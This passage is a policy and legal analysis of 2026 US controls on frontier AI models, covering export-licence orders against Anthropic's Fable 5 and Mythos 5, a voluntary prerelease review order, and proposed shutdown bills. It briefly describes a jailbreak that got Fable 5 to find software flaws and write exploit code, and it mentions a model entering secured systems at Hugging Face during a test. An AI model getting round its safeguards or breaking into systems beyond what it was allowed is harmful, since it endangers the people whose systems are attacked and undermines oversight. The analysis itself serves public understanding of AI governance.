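Independent researchers have fewer options than companies. Anthropic's two higher tiers and Daybreak Red do not take applications from individuals, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher describes being refused after passing the identity check, although Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once. The researcher also says that OpenAI's support staff had no way to pass the complaint on. This is one unverified account, so it cannot show how common such cases are, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

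Admitted users may still have their requests refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates on frontier models. At the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra still applied its standard safeguards to Blue members. Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is stronger for tasks that open-weight models can already do, where refusing a defender protects nobody, than for tasks that only the restricted models can do.

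Foreign applicants face further obstacles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the grounds for refusal include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A government's decision can cut off even approved foreign users, as happened in June 2026.

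The companies reply that most defensive work does not need special access. Anthropic's public models can review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. Its separate product Claude Security lets customers scan their software with Mythos, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that more than 30 open-source projects had joined OpenAI's effort to find and fix their flaws. Repairing a widely used program helps everyone who installs the fix, including people who could never have qualified for the model, but it does much less for a hospital with its own unusual software.

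*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access. It asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. Anthropic now publishes fairly detailed criteria and lets rejected applicants try again, but it also decides the second application. A licensing authority would make many of the same mistakes just as often, but the law could require it to give reasons and let applicants appeal to someone else.

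## Export licences applied to AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which customers get their strongest models, but the US government can overrule them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models. The department had no AI licensing law to use, so it relied on export law, which lawmakers designed for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. Lawyers disagree about whether someone abroad who queries a model on an American server receives an export.

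### How dual-use controls work

Dual-use items, such as fast chips and precision machine tools, are civilian products that also have military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

The regulations apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), they cover all such items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign items that contain enough American parts or come directly from American technology. They generally exclude publicly available software and information, so a developer usually needs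 no export licence to publish a model's weights, however capable the model is.

Most exports that fall under the regulations do not need a licence. Whether one is needed depends partly on the destination and on the item's number on the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items by their technical features. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the number 3A090, and a company needs a licence to ship them to China but generally not to France.

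Other rules depend on the customer and the purpose, and can apply to items not on the list. Under section 744.22 of the regulations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is meant for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law also treats this as an export to the person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, if an employer would need a licence to send certain chip designs to India, it also needs one before showing them to an Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

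BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or a comment period, and the government does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule.

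### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the US export control list in January 2025, days before the administration left office. The rule mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and close allies could have moved weights to most countries under an exception. For most other transfers, the exporter would have needed a licence and could have expected a refusal.

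The rule applied to copies of a model. A foreign customer using a model over an API would not have received the weights, so the developer would not have needed a licence to serve that customer.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), though many accounts date the repeal to the 2025 announcement. The control on weights was therefore still formally in place when the department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but the department relied on other provisions.

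### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

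At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The restriction did not cover Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model, which some legal commentaries confuse with Mythos 5.

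Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would obey but disagreed with the decision, and that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

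The department relaxed the controls on 26 June. Under a second letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded model, remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

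On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" fits a licensing system better than the voluntary reviews set out in Executive Order 14409. The department could impose the requirement again by sending another is-informed letter, even without the right Lutnick reserved on 26 June.

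Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter to block the technique that Amazon reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter stops it in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards;
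- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this continued existing work. But the department had linked the models' return to Anthropic's cooperation, so other developers could reasonably conclude that they should offer early access too.

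### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, made the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the department reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026).

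If officials were right about the danger, they had good reason to act quickly, because a public rulemaking can take months and attackers could have used the model in the meantime. Anthropic also accepted that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the government could not expect the safeguards to stop every attack.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It repeated Amazon's tests with less capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export law could not have kept anyone from using. Anthropic also reported that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

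The comparison shows that the examples in the report were harmless, but not that the technique would have failed on harder tasks. Anthropic responds that it deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique unlocked only requests within that margin, not the model's dangerous abilities. Outsiders would need Amazon's report and the government's own tests to judge who was right.

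Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It measures how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June technique would score low on the first measure. A licensing authority could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, but letting the developer calculate the score would be unwise.

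The choice of target also made critics doubt the government's motives. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls. These facts don't disprove the security concern, but the department could have answered the suspicion of favouritism more easily if it had tested competing models against a published standard.

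The controls did not match the stated danger very well either, because they applied only to foreigners, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Transformer argues that the administration wanted the model off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. An official's remark to Axios supports the first claim. He said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences.

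### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on access to the running model. Export law fits some of these controls better than others.

| What the department might control | Fit with existing export law | Who needs permission to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, since a copy can move from one country or person to another | Foreign employees who handle the weights; anyone abroad who gets a copy |
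| Particular answers | Possible, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for that information |
| Any use of the model | Weak, according to BIS's own earlier opinions | Every foreign user |

The June controls covered all use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three advisory opinions in which BIS had taken a different view of cloud services, and notes that they were still on the BIS website.

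In the first opinion, from 2009, BIS found that when a customer uses rented computing power to produce controlled data and then exports the data, the exporter is the customer, not the provider. In 2011 BIS concluded that such a provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technical staff who could see customers' controlled data on its network. The 2014 opinion is closest to the Anthropic case. BIS found that no software is exported when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins credit this opinion with letting online software services grow without each customer's visit being treated as a possible export.

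Advisory opinions address particular facts, so they do not settle every later case. The government could argue that an AI model is unlike an accounting program because it can write new technical information for the user. An answer that explained how to build a controlled device might be an export of technology. That argument would support controlling such answers, but Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole.

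Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the government will cite distillation, which is training a new model on many of an existing model's answers, to argue that access is an export. If distillation can copy what the existing model has learned, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Anthropic's own complaints that Chinese companies copied Claude this way would support the argument.

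According to the essay, the regulations on ordinary software pose a problem for this argument. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like it from object code. BIS also stated in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed to anyone. Distillation requires a very large number of answers, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use or suspicious accounts than to ban a Canadian from asking a single question.

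The controls were easier to justify when they applied to foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because in those cases the deemed-export rule operates much as its drafters intended. But restricting these employees could also do the most damage to security, since some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The department removed this restriction for Mythos 5 on 26 June.

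### The statutes and the lawsuit

Even if access counts as an export, the department needed a legal reason to require a licence for it. Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations, under which BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in the listed countries. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but they know of no earlier case in which the department used this ground to require a licence for every foreign person.

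The government could reply that foreign agencies would evade a narrower control. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Singapore or use a French customer's stolen login. This is a serious argument because developers have trouble detecting false identities. However, it is a stronger reason for stricter checks on customers in friendly countries than for treating a British hospital as a likely channel to Russian intelligence.

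Lutnick also relied on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had first followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section. If the law requires that process before an interim control, the department would have trouble showing that a letter sent three days after the models' release complied.

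Sanctions law might also have supported the department's action. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, and it covers a wider range of transactions than export controls do. But Congress has barred the use of the main sanctions statute against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that neither export controls nor sanctions law clearly supports what the department did.

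Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had employees in Canada and used Fable 5 to build and run its own platform. It claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

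Congress has exempted most decisions under that Act from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore usually has to show that the department acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it decided unreasonably. Legion's case was still pending when the department lifted the controls a week later. The government could then also argue that nothing remained for the court to decide, and Legion could answer that the department might impose the controls again. If courts accept the government's argument in such cases, the government could repeatedly use a legally doubtful power and lift the controls each time before a judge ruled.

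Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method. BIS could publish the technical features of the models that concern it and put those models in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for sensitive items it has not yet classified. It did this in 2020 with software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence, although the question of remote access would remain.

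### Congress and the November rule

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would settle much of that question. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A foreign engineer in Seattle who used a model on a server in Virginia would apparently meet this definition. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which items and users need a licence.

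Critics of the June controls see the bill as evidence that the department lacked the power it used. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version, said that under current law BIS has "no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced American chips remotely. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says, more cautiously, that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. Courts might give either statement limited weight, since legislators' views in 2025 are indirect evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

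The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with chips, because Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American ones have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The Senate version refers to training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking or abusive surveillance. The House text is broader. *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion piece in The Blaze, objects that this breadth could subject ordinary customers in allied countries to licensing. The piece proposes requiring licences for transfers of frontier weights but normally allowing use of a monitored service.

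In late November the bill had passed only the House (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act, into the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). It includes provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Because those provisions concern chips, they would not resolve whether Anthropic needs a licence to answer a foreigner's question.

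BIS has already acted on chips. Since 19 November 2026, anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for one chip is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold corresponds to

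12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips.

At half their peak speed, 758 of these chips would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than those that developers use to train frontier models, although a Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips without exceeding the limit. A data centre abroad that already supplies more than the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote computing used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries.

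This rule avoids the legal weakness of the June controls. BIS requires the licence for the chip, a physical item that someone exports or transfers, and gives the customer's remote access as the reason, so it does not have to claim that renting a computer is itself an export. The rule also has a public threshold and a comment period until 19 January 2027, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

### Allies, foreign companies and China

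Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The controls took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced models. Chatham House warns that excluding allied governments and their AI safety institutes leaves fewer people able to study the models and prepare for a shared crisis.

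Foreign companies learned that they could lose access to a model overnight through no fault of their own. American companies with foreign staff might have given a foreign national access unintentionally, for example if a Canadian contractor in Texas used an internal tool that sent requests to the models automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised these companies to look for such tools.

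HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. With reliable data, the company could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners. This would spare American customers, but it would also make such orders less disruptive at home and so easier for the government to issue.

Some foreign commentators took the shutdown as proof that their countries needed their own models. Kohli (2026) made this case for India two days after the letter, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) thinks this reaction misread the event. He allows that the controls may have been mistaken or excessive, but sees no deliberate move against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view. But a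 company choosing a supplier has to consider how long it might lose service, whatever the government intended.

William Reinsch, who once ran the department's export controls, describes the longer-term risk in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Too little control lets adversaries obtain technology with military uses, while too much deprives US companies of the sales that fund their next products and drives buyers to foreign alternatives. He recalls this happening with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. Buyers can change AI suppliers faster than satellite suppliers, sometimes by altering a few lines of code, though a weaker model may not do the same work.

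China could gain those customers, but it may restrict its own models too. The Blaze's opinion piece cited reports in July that Beijing was preparing to limit overseas access to its most advanced models, even as second-tier Chinese firms sought customers whom American controls might drive away. In the autumn China proposed tighter export controls on AI. A foreign company that replaced Claude with a model hosted in China could therefore face the same risk of losing access. An open-weight model on the company's own computers would be safer, since neither government could switch it off, but it might be less capable.

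## Government review before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. This is a much milder form of oversight than the export controls the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models ten days later. Developers may formally decline, but people inside and outside the industry have questioned since that month whether they really can.

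### The procedure in the order

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work.

A participating developer first asks whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director sets the threshold for this after consulting CISA and White House officials. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". A leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

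The order limits the government's head start over the partners to 30 days, but it does not limit how long a model stays with the partners before everyone else can use it. The total wait therefore has no cap. The procedure also ends without a decision to pass or fail the model, so a company that officials ask to wait has no deadline to hold them to and no refusal to challenge.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps that could open if major developers do not take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers.

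Section 3(c) disclaims any authority to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer applies only to section 3(c), and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The export controls therefore did not breach the order's wording, although the Center for American Progress calls the government's conduct a stark contradiction of it. Under section 5, the order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court. A developer whose secrets leaked from a review could not sue for breach of the order's promise of confidentiality, though other laws might help it.

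Some in the industry accepted the order's description of the review as voluntary. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach", and a software company's technology chief thought the order would give agencies early warning without creating an approval regime.

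### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody could read

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Sam Altman instead announced what he called "bad news", a limited preview at the government's request. The administration cleared the broad launch 12 days later, although the classified benchmark was not due until August and officials had published no other standard for the model to meet. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. He said the administration lacked the experts it needed because it had earlier been dismissive about risk.

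Accounts of the preview differ on who chose the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. PYMNTS and RANE describe the partners as approved or vetted by the government. Requiring the government's consent would be much closer to licensing than notifying it would be.

The administration finished the framework by the deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed by tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details of the finished version when they attended a White House briefing on 4 August. An official told Axios that the government was working with many more companies than the best-known three, and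 that it would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. CBS News obtained confirmation that the document existed, but no description of it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

The case for secrecy covers only the benchmark. Officials could publish how a company applies, how long each stage takes and who signs the result without revealing any test questions.

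Most of what the public knows about the policy's contents comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Such models were less capable than the best closed ones, and an American review could not have bound the Chinese companies that make many of them. But if the exemption has no upper limit on capability, an American developer could avoid review of a powerful model by publishing its weights, which is the only kind of release it cannot undo.

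The exemption did not give smaller developers a say in the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. Companies that have read the framework can plan launches around it, which gives them an advantage over companies that must guess whether their next model is covered. Semafor noted that companies that have not read it might have to decide whether to opt in without having been briefed.

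The partner list caused similar trouble. Early access to a new model lets a company fix its software before attackers can use the model, and perhaps build products before its competitors. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place on the list as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. A bank that Anthropic had chosen for Project Glasswing, for instance, could not assume that the government would choose it too.

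The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release. Developers meanwhile kept launching stronger models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and outsiders had no published criteria for judging whether such a model should have gone through the review.

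### Whether this is licensing

The events of June 2026 fit the definition of de facto licensing, in which companies wait for approval the law does not require, because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. By the government's account, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw a model, and it then faced export controls. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a similar request and received clearance. Conner thinks OpenAI had certainly taken note of what happened to its competitor, and this is hard to doubt. The Brennan Center (2026) had suggested on 16 June, before the GPT-5.6 preview, that the ban on foreign users might show how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

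The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that companies had their own good reasons to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers examine their models since 2024, long before anyone threatened them with export controls. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. A developer may also want the NSA's help finding out what its model can do, and a launch that follows a federal review is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

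Dean Ball opposes a single licensing body, but according to the James Madison Institute, he and Kevin Frazier proposed in the spring that developers share substantially more capable models with the Commerce Department's testers a few weeks before release. The order, as written, does something similar. Under their proposal, unlike in the case of GPT-5.6, the government would use the time to identify and prepare for threats, and the developer would keep its launch date.

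"De facto licensing" is therefore an accurate description of what happened to two developers in June and July 2026. The evidence that it describes a lasting system is weaker, because it covers only a few weeks, before the government had finished its own procedure. The label would no longer fit if a developer released a covered model over official objections without consequences. No such case is publicly known, perhaps because officials have rarely objected or because developers give way before the objections become public.

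Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect in either case. Conner imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. He also fears that they could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration has issued an order against "woke AI" and is fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter, so developers could reasonably wonder whether officials were judging only their models' hacking abilities. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, shares the worry and expects each administration to use any regulatory power to block releases for its own ends. Secret criteria also make it harder to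 answer the Cato Institute's question about who decides, under the White House accord, whether a company's controls are good enough.

### Who does the testing

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), has examined frontier models longer than any other civilian US government body. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for telling the public about the tests. Many other leading developers joined in spring 2026.

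CAISI's budget is $10 million, which would pay for 20 specialists and leave nothing for computing if each cost $500,000 a year, as assumed earlier for developers' security staff. California expected that supervising AI auditors, without testing any models itself, could cost the state the same amount. The executive order gives several agencies more work but no new money, because it relies on funds that Congress has already appropriated.

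CAISI also has little formal authority. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the Secretary of Commerce is only consulted, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA knows far more about hacking than CAISI, a small civilian centre. But the NSA's work is mostly secret, and it has no experience of running a licensing office that gives applicants reasons and deadlines.

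The FRONTIER Act would return the main role to the Department of Commerce by creating an Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult them before suspending a model. Under the House text, however, the Secretary could issue or lift an order without the Under Secretary's agreement. A technical expert serving as Under Secretary who thought a model harmless could put that view on record but could not prevent the Secretary, a political appointee, from suspending it.

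### Three ways to stop a model

The leading bills would all let developers release models without waiting for permission each time, but would give someone the power to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would license only the outside assessors of the very largest developers. An assessor that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The table compares that Act's emergency power with the one in Anthropic's draft bill and with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July.

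| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Foreseeable, near-term risk of similar size | A serious incident, outside structured testing |
| Evidence | A written finding; for the first 45 days, a preliminary determination | The case that Commerce presents in court | The developer's report, due within 15 days |
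| Who may halt a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Burden | On the Secretary, if the developer asks for a hearing | On Commerce, before the model stops | On the department, to show that a covered incident occurred |
| Appeal | Expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | Ordinary appeal from the judge's order | By default, ordinary court review of agency orders |

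The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act fastest. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip both if the danger is too imminent. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot simply issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding. If the developer asks for an order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. An order also covers fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output.

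The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so one provisional order could have covered them. The Secretary would have had to send committees in Congress a copy of the order within three days and tell Anthropic what would end the suspension. The export regulations required neither step. But the Secretary publishes final orders and not provisional ones, so the public would have seen the decision to lift the order and perhaps little of the reasoning for imposing it.

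It is doubtful that the June jailbreak would have met the Act's test. The Secretary would have needed to find a material risk of deaths or damage on the scale in the table, from help with a cyber weapon that was "not publicly available". Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, would help it argue that the assistance was already available. But the bill's explicit exclusion for accessible information would not apply, because it covers only information from "a source other than a foundation model". The drafters evidently did not want developers of equally dangerous models to be protected by pointing to one another.

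According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the emergency power would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Despite this apparent bar on repeating the June controls, a future Secretary could claim that they rest on a different ground, because Lutnick had justified them by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

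Anthropic's draft gives developers the most protection, since a model stays in use until a judge is persuaded to stop it. Judges can act within hours when necessary, but they would depend on technical evidence that they are poorly placed to assess, and even a day's delay could matter in a cyberattack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it difficult to stop its own products, though the harm thresholds in its draft are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act.

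The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, which the other two powers depend on. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations at half the chip's peak speed. That is close to the threshold of 10^26 operations in other American laws, and the number of operations that $100 million buys would rise automatically as computing became cheaper.

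The revenue condition is harder to defend because, if read literally, it would exclude any system in its first months on the market, when nobody knows how people will misuse it. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face prompted much of the interest in the bill, but the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the new power might not have applied to it.

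Proposals in the Senate range more widely. Crowell & Moring describe a framework from Maria Cantwell that would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities and loss of control over agents. Mark Warner's would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models. Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September alongside Representative Greg Casar's House version, goes much further and would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. Its definition of superintelligence includes the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation, which models had already shown at Hugging Face. If meeting only a few of the criteria were enough to qualify, the ban could apply to systems already on sale.

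### The bills after the November elections

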